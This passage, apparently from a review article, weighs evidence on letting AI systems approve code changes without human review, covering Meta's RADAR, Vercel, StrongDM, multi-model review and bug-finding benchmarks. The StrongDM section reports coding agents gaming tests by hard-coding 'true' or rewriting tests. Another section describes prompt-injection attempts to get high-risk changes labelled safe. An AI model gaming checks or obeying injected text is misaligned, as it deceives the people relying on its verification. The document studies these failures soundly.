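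To justify dropping the human reviewer, Meta would need to show that the changes RADAR approved would have done about as much harm if a person had reviewed them. The paper's best evidence is an unclearly worded footnote, which seems to say that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Meta built the system and made this judgment in hindsight, probably about a small number of cases. Adams and colleagues publish no counts, but if other changes caused incidents at the 0.17 percent rate in the earlier data, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes.

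More bugs may still appear, because some take months to surface and a large share of the changes RADAR has reviewed may be recent. At 25,000 changes a day, it could have reviewed them all in about three weeks.

The claim that Meta could safely loosen its criteria has even less support. The company moved a risk threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automatic approvals "without degrading safety". They report an approval rate of 60.31 percent after the switch, but don't give the earlier rate. Their revert and incident figures combine all 535,000 changes from before and after the switch, so a later rise in incidents might not show.

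Adams and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They point out that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout, and that other rules may have changed along with the threshold. Teams can fix a bug without declaring an incident, and when several changes merge close together, investigators may blame the wrong one. Meta also tests heavily and releases changes gradually, which limits the damage from a bad approval, so a company with weaker tests may not get the same results.

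A randomized trial would settle much of this. Meta could also send a random half of the changes RADAR approves to a human reviewer, then compare how often the changes in each half are reverted. Reverts are more common than incidents, so measuring them would give an answer sooner. Meta already runs randomized trials of code review, though on its riskiest changes.

### Similar systems at other companies

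Vercel has published the closest thing to that trial. A language model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high risk and always need human approval, as does any change to 100 or more files. Software approves low-risk pull requests. Vercel tuned the labels for about three weeks, then showed them to engineers, and only then let a low-risk label replace human approval. It would have ended the experiment if the revert rate had exceeded three times the usual 1.7 percent.

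Of 671 low-risk changes that merged without review, developers reverted none. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, or 0.39 percent. This is a much fairer comparison than Meta's, because both groups had the same low-risk label. Even when people reviewed them, low-risk changes had less than a quarter of the usual revert rate, which confirms that selection explains most of the gap between them and the average change.

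The result is encouraging but weak. Engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so for the changes they were less sure about. Zero reverts in 671 changes is also statistically compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6 percent, about one and a half times the rate in the reviewed group.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, lets an AI agent approve about 19 percent of its pull requests. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that developers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the code, so they are weak evidence about whether a person or an agent should review it. Engineers may also give agents easier tasks, which would lower the revert rate for AI-written changes. Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage,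 but this would be true at any company that requires human approval for every change, however good its reviewers were.

In its first two weeks at Rewind, the AI reviewer classified about 40 percent of pull requests as fit for automatic approval. One of those weeks was a trial in which its verdicts had no effect. Many of these pull requests were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library whose code Rewind had already tested. When people also reviewed a change the system had approved, they agreed about 99 percent of the time, but they could see its verdict first. Rewind is more cautious than Meta in requiring a person to merge any change that a bot wrote. North presents this rule as a way to preserve separation of duties, since no AI system can both write a change and release it.

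These companies disagree about how large a change an agent should accept. Intercom's agent refuses large changes, which pushes engineers to break them up. Rewind's accepts changes of up to about 10,000 lines, because the company thinks what a change touches matters more than its length.

The Claude Code team sorts changes into three tiers, which need approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of its code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't rise. According to Wang, the team counts time spent repairing bad code as part of the time spent on review, so a shortcut that only creates more repairs doesn't count as saving time.

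RADAR has spread beyond Meta's private code. In May, developers of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, planned their own version. PyTorch (2026) described it as a way to remove friction from changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the project's standards. Because RADAR depends on trusting the author, only maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the same files can use PyTorch's version, and a person still has to decide whether to approve pull requests from outsiders. PyTorch has since introduced the system under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

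### Dangerous changes that look safe

Every system of this kind will sometimes put a dangerous change in the low-risk group. In the example above, 4 of the 10 harmful changes were among the 900 that looked safe. Amazon's streaming service has tested a model meant to let safe changes through during its code freezes. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), the model caught 78.8 percent of incident-causing changes in past data, so it would have let through about one in five of them. The team had not yet tried it during a live event.

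Supporters reply that people miss dangerous changes too. Of the changes Vercel had to roll back during its experiment, only one caused an incident. The model had labeled it high risk, but a person reviewed and approved it anyway. One case proves little, but it shows that human review doesn't guarantee catching the problem.

An attacker might also try to get a harmful change labeled safe, perhaps with hidden instructions, which OWASP warns about. Vercel strips out invisible characters that could carry them, never automatically approves changes from unknown authors and gives the model no ability to run code or open files. Vercel says the worst outcome of a successful attack would be the automatic approval of one low-risk change. That seems too optimistic, because the attack would aim to make a *high-risk* change look low-risk. Vercel's fixed rules offer better protection, because they require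 a person to review any change to certain protected files, regardless of how the model labels it.

### Where the saved attention goes

The argument for risk-based approval depends on reviewers spending the time they save on riskier changes. Adams and colleagues present no evidence that this happened at Meta, but Vercel has some from its own reviewers. Their average load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers also raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent. They approved about the same share of high-risk changes without proper scrutiny, 11.9 percent compared with 12.4 percent before.

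The evidence that extra attention helps is stronger when Meta directs it at risky changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5 percent. Some went through normal review. The others got an additional reviewer who knew the code, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. This second group received more comments and revisions. The share whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. The trial measured success by the risk score, so it is still unclear whether the extra reviewers prevented any incidents.

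Many developers would accept help with sorting changes but don't want software to make the final decision. Houck describes earlier research in which developers asked for AI that flags high-risk changes and handles routine checks, but rejected AI that merges code by itself or takes final accountability. One developer objected to a tool that acts only as "a red-light / green-light".

Automatic approval also means fewer people learn about each change. At Vercel, 43 percent of low-risk pull requests still got a review that nobody required, partly because some teams value review as a way to share knowledge. Human authors at Meta can also choose to have their changes reviewed, but a change from a bot can merge without anyone on the team knowing about it. Based on a network analysis they don't publish, Adams and colleagues call the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge "currently favorable",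 because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They also warn that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more of the code, and Meta has already expanded its role by moving from P25 to P50.

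## The case for ending mandatory human review

Meta sends a change to a person unless it qualifies for automatic approval. Some engineers would reverse that default and have software approve changes unless there is a particular reason to involve a person. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues for this at length in *The End of Code Review*. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. An agent's approval would be enough for everything else, including most new features and bug fixes.

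The proposal differs most from Meta's policy on those everyday features and fixes. RADAR would send the shop's new delivery-fee rule to a person for review. Under Monperrus's proposal, the rule could merge on an agent's approval unless the shop had classified its pricing as high-risk.

### Monperrus's three premises

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every purpose of review faster and at lower cost than people. A person usually reads only the diff, while an agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then write a fix and run it. Human reviewers are also poor at finding deep logic errors, according to *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper about Microsoft that Monperrus cites.

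The evidence that agents do better is thinner. Monperrus relies most on two studies of AI review, from 2022 and 2023. Much of the other evidence is agents' progress on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Early models solved under 2 percent of them, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70 percent. But SWE-bench doesn't test whether agents can find problems, as a reviewer must, because every task starts with a description of one.

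Monperrus lists team awareness among the purposes of review but never argues that agents can provide it. For knowledge transfer, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update documentation at each merge, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. The 2015 paper complicates this case because it also concluded that review is valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

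The next premise concerns the common arrangement in which agents write the code and people review all of it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible changes, and reviewers approve them because they look right and pass the tests. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention. The reports of rubber-stamping at Microsoft fit this description. The failure of human review at high volume doesn't show that machine review is adequate, so this premise supports the conclusion only if the first one holds.

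The last premise is that the benefits of human review no longer justify the time it takes. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review, which in a company with 100 developers is the working time of 10 to 15 people. Code authors also often wait more than a day for a response. The hours and delays stay the same while agents leave fewer and fewer bugs that only a person would catch. Whether review is still justified depends on how much damage those bugs would do if no one caught them. Monperrus asserts that the break-even point has passed but doesn't estimate that damage.

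### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access a company's systems, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team that writes no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) includes "Code must not be reviewed by humans" among the team's rules. According to StrongDM's blog, people decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what limits apply. Agents then write, test and revise the code until it works.

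The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true", or by rewriting the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside testing team. Willison, a software developer and blogger, visited StrongDM in October 2025.

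In one scenario for the online shop, a customer might place an order of exactly 50 euros, get free delivery, cancel, and get back the amount they paid. Agents would act out many versions of this, and a model would judge each result. McCarthy calls the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user "satisfaction", so 970 good results in 1,000 runs would mean 97 percent satisfaction. This scenario would expose the refund bug even if nobody had noticed that the fee and refund code were connected. It would not reveal that business customers were supposed to keep paying for delivery, unless someone had put that in a scenario too.

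StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack, Okta and Google Drive, which limit how often a program can contact them. The team had agents build imitations of these services, largely from their public documentation, and checked the imitations against the services' published client libraries. The team can now run thousands of test scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. But if an imitation behaves differently from the original, the software may pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

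McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the approach much less interesting at that price. McCarthy publishes no figures for escaped bugs, reverts or incidents, so outsiders can't compare the factory's software with human-reviewed software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitations, which makes it hard to trace responsibility for a failure.

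Others skip human review for only some of their code. Osmani quotes Peter Steinberger, a developer who watches agents work and looks at key parts but says "most code I don't read". Osmani warns that developers who skip review without strong tests are only postponing the work. CodeRabbit's chief executive told VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review (Kerner, 2026). The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers release risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves.

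### Monitoring and rollback

Tests and scenarios run before a release, but afterwards a company without human review depends on monitoring to detect problems and on rollback to undo the changes that caused them. For example, it could release a change to 1 percent of its customers, compare their error rate with everyone else's, and automatically restore the old version if theirs is higher.

This works well for crashes and slow pages. The refund bug would cause neither, and the shop would lose a few euros on each cancelled order until someone checked the accounts. Rollback also can't recover leaked data. Monperrus would rely on monitoring for ethical problems as well, arguing that they should be addressed during planning and in checks after release. But if a change began recording customers' private messages, monitoring would detect it only after the recording had started.

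### Whether one AI can check another

Without human reviewers, the main safeguard against a model's mistakes is another review, by a different model or the same one. Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may approve a bad change without any sign of doubt. The paper's main remedy is to have several agents review each change, possibly using different models, and to merge only if they all agree. Monperrus also recommends that AI reviewers learn to answer "I don't know".

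A second reviewer adds more when it misses different bugs from the first. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 bugs and each of two reviewers misses 30. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 30 percent of the 30 bugs the first missed, which leaves 9. If both miss the same 30, the second reviewer adds nothing.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bugs that both miss, out of 100 |
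|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 9 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 30 |

A third independent reviewer would reduce the 9 to about 3. A third with the same blind spots would still leave 30.

Measured results fall between these extremes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, together found 64 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. With those scores, both reviewers would have missed about 54 of the same errors if their misses were independent, and 86 if their blind spots overlapped fully. They both missed 65, about a third of the way from independence to complete overlap.

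Part of the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. The pair also scored lower in other runs. Only a third of the material was code, and on that third a single Claude review scored slightly higher than a single GPT-5.4 review. Repeated reviews also varied considerably, with three runs of the same Claude set-up finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic" is therefore wrong for at least this set-up.

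Monperrus has also helped test whether agents make independent mistakes when they write code. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents using models from several companies. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

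When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures per million inputs still fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the individual programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two sound ones can outvote. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, probably because most of their members shared a mistake. Requiring several AI reviewers to agree has the same limitation, because a bug they all miss will still merge.

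Choosing models from different developers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which is a reason to mix developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found about as much correlation between models from different developers as between models from the same one. Neither paper tested code review, so a company relying on two models should measure how often both miss the same bugs in its own code. Text in the material under review can also mislead an AI reviewer, and Monperrus concedes that this problem has no complete solution.

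### Models reviewing their own code

Having a model review its own code can help, even though it may repeat its mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote each program. Then either the same model or the other one reviewed the program without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows how many programs passed hidden tests.

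| Model that wrote the program | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems at first. Reviewing its own programs, it fixed 21 of the failures and broke 6 programs that had worked, while Claude's review fixed 26 and broke 5. Most of the benefit came from a second look, even by the same model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, so a reviewer from another company can make the code worse if it is weaker than the author. The experiment's design exaggerates that harm because the reviewer's version automatically replaced the original, whereas the author of a normal pull request can ignore a bad comment.

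Self-checking works less well when the model bases its check on the faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models wrote tests for faulty programs they had produced. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step did not close the gap. The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect, and most of the models were small and cheap, so stronger models might catch more.

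These results support StrongDM's decision to keep its scenarios apart from the code. They also suggest that a company should have an agent write tests before it writes the program, or in a session without access to the program.

Another worry is that models might favor their own code, though *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that this is mostly a preference for a certain style. Models in the study chose between two solutions to the same problem. When only one solution included a written description of what it did, Claude chose that one 84 percent of the time. The figure was 76 percent when other models had written both. After the researchers removed such surface features, models showed no significant preference for their own code. A different reviewer might share the preference for documented code, and both could miss a bug in it.

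### How common the practice is

Many companies have coding agents check their own work, but few seem to have stopped human review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe in 2026. According to Kerner, 47 percent said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, so at many companies self-review must supplement human review. An earlier LeadDev report found that 57 percent of organizations required manual review of *all* AI-generated code.

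CodeRabbit sponsored the 2026 survey, and it benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing themselves or about a shortage of human reviewers. Still, the respondents' accounts of manual review are not very reassuring. Fifty-eight percent said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22 percent said their organizations track escaped bugs, which a company would need to do to tell whether dropping human review had caused harm.

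The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who had requested the change, while 14 percent chose the person who had approved it. If companies followed the most common answer, they could still hold someone responsible without human review, but that person might never have seen the code.

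Public data from GitHub appears to show much less human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review and another 23 percent had reviews only from AI, so 84 percent had no visible human participation. The remaining 16 percent may overstate human scrutiny, because the count includes brief remarks such as "thanks" and requests for an agent to fix something.

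Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it, and they caution that a maintainer may read a change without commenting. The lack of visible review also does not seem specific to AI-written code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9 percent of those by agents and 69.2 percent of those by people showed no human participation.

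Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes and found no human review for about 14 percent of the human-written ones. The large gap between that figure and 69.2 percent suggests that the two studies measured different things, so the 84 percent figure is weak evidence that projects have given up human review.

When an agent reviews agent-written code on GitHub, it is usually reviewing its own. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found 928 conversations in 300 open-source projects where an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94 percent of them the same agent had written the code. The 928 conversations were only 0.3 percent of all the review conversations in the study, which ended in November 2025.

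### People miss bugs too, and models are improving

Supporters say that critics compare AI reviewers with an ideal human reviewer who doesn't exist. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) offers some evidence from one open-source team. Cate, a former engineering manager, used Claude models to turn the team's past review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The checks found about 700 problems, 71 percent of which no human or AI reviewer had raised. Ninety-two percent of the pull requests had only one human reviewer, and in 65 cases a reviewer who had objected to a problem in one change let the same problem through in another.

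Most of these problems were missing tests or breaches of coding rules, and missing them seemed to do little harm. Of the 345 missed problems that Claude could trace, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for similar code. The code had been in use for only two to 42 days, so more bugs may appear. Claude had also decided what counted as a problem. Still, the results support Monperrus's claim that one rushed human reviewer provides little assurance.

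A poor human reviewer can still be useful if they catch bugs that the AI misses. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30 of 100 bugs and a person misses 60. If their errors are independent, about 18 bugs would get past both of them, compared with 30 if the AI reviewed alone. Supporters of ending mandatory review therefore need to show that few extra bugs would get through without the person, and evidence that people miss many bugs isn't enough to show this.

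They also point out that models are improving quickly. Newer models have already replaced those in the experiments above, and a second reviewer would matter much less if the first missed only 10 bugs in 100. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models also make more similar errors. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the bugs the first misses.

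Better models would still lack information that nobody gave them. Monperrus accepts this and would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to. Those changes are hard to recognize in advance. An agent without information about the finance team's unwritten agreement would have no basis for flagging a change for human review.

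## Which bugs AI reviewers find and which they miss

Whether code needs a human reviewer depends partly on which bugs an AI reviewer misses. In several large tests published in 2026, AI reviewers had trouble finding broadly the same kinds of bugs, but detection rates ranged from under 10 percent to almost 80 percent, largely because the tests used different models and different code.

### Why matching human comments is a poor test

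The obvious way to test an AI reviewer is to give it an old pull request and compare its comments with the human reviewer's. Early studies compared them by counting shared words, which can give a correct comment a low score and a wrong one a high score. Suppose the colleague at the online shop had written that the condition should be "50 or more" instead of "more than 50". An AI comment that customers with an order of exactly 50 euros still pay for delivery would score badly because it describes the same bug in different words. A comment that swapped the colleague's two phrases would score almost perfectly, even though it recommends the buggy condition.

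A language model can compare the meaning of an AI review with that of a human's comments, but those comments are still the standard, including their nitpicks and omissions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) improves on this by turning human comments into tests that a computer can run. A coding agent edits the code as the AI review advises, and the benchmark counts the issue as found if the edited code passes. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex found only about 40 percent of the issues. This score still measures agreement with human reviewers, who tended to raise different issues from the agents.

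Another way to test AI reviewers is to start from known failures. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used reports of faults that had cost Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, money. The researchers traced each fault to the change that introduced it, then checked whether an AI reviewer would have flagged that change. The published percentages imply 45 cases, of which older systems trained on past review comments found at most one. The best of the team's own set-ups found 19, or 42 percent, but 91 percent of its comments were counted as false alarms. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include every comment about anything other than the known fault.

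Lu and colleagues also tried having a model check the comments before posting them. With the largest model they tested, this lowered the false-alarm rate from 88 to 75 percent, but it also lowered the detection rate from 31 to 20 percent. The models are long out of date, but later benchmarks also trace known bugs back to their source.

### How CRBugBench works

The largest of these is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It consists of bugs that humans confirmed and fixed. The public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 GitHub projects. Half involve bugs that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and the other half involve escaped bugs. Another 800 tasks come from two very large private repositories at one company.

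The first half still relies on human comments, but only after heavy filtering. The team started with 1.4 million review discussions, discarded unsuitable ones and sampled 8,639 of the rest. A language model then kept the 865 that concerned bugs rather than style, naming or other matters. When the researchers checked 40 finished tasks by hand, 37 described a real bug that a reviewer could have found, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score only a little over 90 percent.

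For each task, the agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, the proposed change, and its title and description. The agent isn't told that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings by severity, and three language models from different companies vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The main score is recall at 5, which counts only the top five findings.

### Results on public code

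Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older, found 47.7 percent.

| Model | Bugs caught before merge, top 5 | Escaped bugs, top 5 | All bugs, top 5 | All bugs, first finding only | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
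| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 2.9 |

Every model did worse on the escaped bugs, which suggests that many of these bugs are hard to see. Opus 5 still found almost two thirds of them, all in changes that people had merged. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human review.

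Opus 5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on CRBugBench, but 6 points higher when only the first finding in each review is counted. Most of the remaining gain comes from Opus 5's longer lists, since Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two or three findings. The benchmark measures recall, so it can't show whether the additional findings were correct or just gave developers more to read.

A newer model can miss bugs that an older one found. In some comparisons, the replacement missed as many as 8.9 percent of the bugs its predecessor had found, although Opus 5 missed at most 1.2 percent when it was the replacement.

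An Opus 5 review took 9.8 minutes on average and cost $2.97. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, found 78 percent as many bugs at 21 percent of the cost. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have appeared since the experiment, so the best current reviewers can probably do better than 71.9 percent on this kind of code.

### Results on private code

Yang and colleagues report that scores were "up to 25.5%" lower on the private repositories. This most likely means percentage points, because the paper also uses a percent sign for the gains from better prompts, and those gains match differences in points in its tables. If Opus 5's score fell by the full amount, it would have found roughly half of the private bugs, about 46 percent if the figure is in percentage points or about 54 percent if it is a relative decrease.

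The gap exists partly because bugs in the private code were harder to see. Only 22.8 percent were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the public projects. But adjusting for this closed only 20 percent of the gap. The private repositories are also larger, averaging over 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000, and reviewing them may take more knowledge of the company's systems.

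Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the public projects during training, perhaps including the later bug fixes. If so, the public scores are too high. A company with a large private codebase should therefore give more weight to the lower results, although two repositories can't represent private code in general.

### What makes a miss more likely

Yang and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, and expressed the effects as odds ratios. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, so a 70 percent chance means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33.

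The agent was less likely to find bugs in larger changes, with an odds ratio of 0.591 per standard deviation of size. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies the number of changed lines by the same factor. If the agent has a 70 percent chance of finding a bug, that chance would fall to about 58 percent if the change were one standard deviation larger, and to about 45 percent if it were two standard deviations larger.

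The table applies the same calculation to the other main factors, starting from 70 percent each time. For hidden and less severe bugs, it inverts the published ratios of 2.621 and 1.906 so every row shows a disadvantage.

| What is different | Odds ratio | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The change is one standard deviation larger | 0.591 | 58% |
| The change mixes more kinds of edits | 0.795 | 65% |
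| The change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| The bug isn't visible in the diff | 0.382 | 47% |
| The bug is less severe | 0.525 | 55% |
| The bug affects usability instead of function | 0.454 | 51% |

Whether an AI reviewer finds a bug depends most on how visible the bug is. A team can split a large, mixed change into smaller ones, but this wouldn't make a bug like the online shop's refund problem any easier to see.

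The result for bug fixes is more surprising. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents focus on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. Agents may do worse on minor and usability bugs partly because the standard prompt tells them to report only important findings. Neither programming language nor repository size made a significant difference once the regression controlled for the other factors. These are all associations, so changing a factor might not change detection by the amount in the table.

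### Agents that open the right file and still miss the bug

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models, agents opened that file in 95.6 percent of runs, reported a finding in it in 80.2 percent, and described the actual bug in only 56.2 percent. Opus 5 did better on the last two measures, with 91.9 and 75 percent, but it also often commented on the right file without identifying the bug.

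The researchers examined 20 tasks by hand to see why some agents succeeded where others failed. In a few cases, the agents had relied on what the pull request's author wrote. One pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, had a faulty condition. The description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model accepted the condition as correct. In a pull request to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of how the code should work and checked the rest of the file against it.

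This weakness could matter more as coding agents write more of the descriptions. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably describe its code as meeting it, and the AI reviewer may then accept that description.

Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the author's claims. AI reviewers rarely did this, but when Opus 5 reviewed a change to GitExtensions, a desktop program for managing code, it installed the development tools it needed and built a small test, which proved that a required file was missing from the finished program.

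### How people compare

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers alone caught 50 percent of the bugs, Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent, and the two together would have caught 82.1 percent. The human score had to be about 50 percent because the researchers chose about half the tasks from bugs that people had caught and half from bugs they had missed, so it doesn't measure how good people are at review.

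People caught half of the bugs. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the other half, or 32.1 percent of the total, so together they caught 82.1 percent. Opus 5 missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that people caught, which is about 10 percent of the total.

The results depend on the share of bugs that people catch before the merge. The table varies that share and keeps Opus 5's two detection rates fixed.

| Share people catch | Opus 5 alone | Both together | Added by people |
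|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% | 10.2 points |
| 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% | 16.3 points |

While building the benchmark, the team saw similar numbers of bugs caught before and after the merge, but cautions that the split depends on how thoroughly a project reviews its code. The combined figure also assumes that people would review just as carefully when they could see an AI reviewer's findings.

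Human reviewers and AI agents also caught different kinds of bugs. Humans were better at catching maintainability problems, which make code harder to understand or change later; their odds of catching one were 2.7 times the agents' after adjustment. They were worse at catching severe bugs, with 0.45 times the agents' odds, and reliability bugs such as crashes, with 0.59 times the odds.

Some of this difference may come from the way bugs enter the benchmark. If a human reviewer overlooks a bug that causes a crash, users will probably report it, and it then counts as a human miss. Users are less likely to report a confusing function, so that miss may never appear in the data. This would make people look better on maintainability and worse on severe bugs than they really are. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence isn't strong enough for a company to leave severe bugs to software and have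 people review only for maintainability.

### Known security flaws

Several teams have tested AI reviewers on security flaws alone. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, SecPRBench, a benchmark built at the University of Illinois. Most of its 265 tasks are code changes that introduced a real flaw into one of nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. In most cases, the team confirmed the flaw by triggering it in the changed code and checking that the same input did no harm before the change or after the later fix. An AI reviewer gets credit only if it explains the cause of the flaw.

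The best four models found about three quarters of the flaws: Grok 4.6 (78.1 percent), GPT-6 Sol (76.2), GLM 5.3 (74.7) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.0). The differences between these four aren't statistically significant. The weakest of the eight, MiniMax M3, found 32.5 percent. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and missed only four that the older model had found, which supports the view that CRBugBench's results are already somewhat dated.

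None of the eight models found 23 of the flaws. If their misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than one. The four weaker models found only one flaw that the top four all missed.

The hard cases resemble those in CRBugBench. Models found about 70 percent of flaws whose cause was in one file, but under 40 percent of those whose cause was spread over five or more. They found nearly three quarters of memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but only about half of logic errors.

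Wrong diagnoses were common here too. In 68 percent of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one nine-line change to curl, a widely used download tool, the program used memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the file, but four said the program had failed to release the memory, and the three GPT models called the flaw a logic bug. The 68 percent figure may overstate how close the models came to the answer, because the diff nearly always included the flawed file and any finding in that file counted.

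An AI reviewer can object to a dangerous change without identifying the flaw in it, and a team that only checks whether the reviewer objected could easily overlook this. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave CodeRabbit's reviewer 31 pull requests with security flaws. It raised objections serious enough to block 24 of them but identified the security flaw in only 16 of those. In the other eight, the author could have fixed everything CodeRabbit reported and still merged the flaw. CodeRabbit found none of the seven flaws that required evidence from outside the pull request's files to identify.

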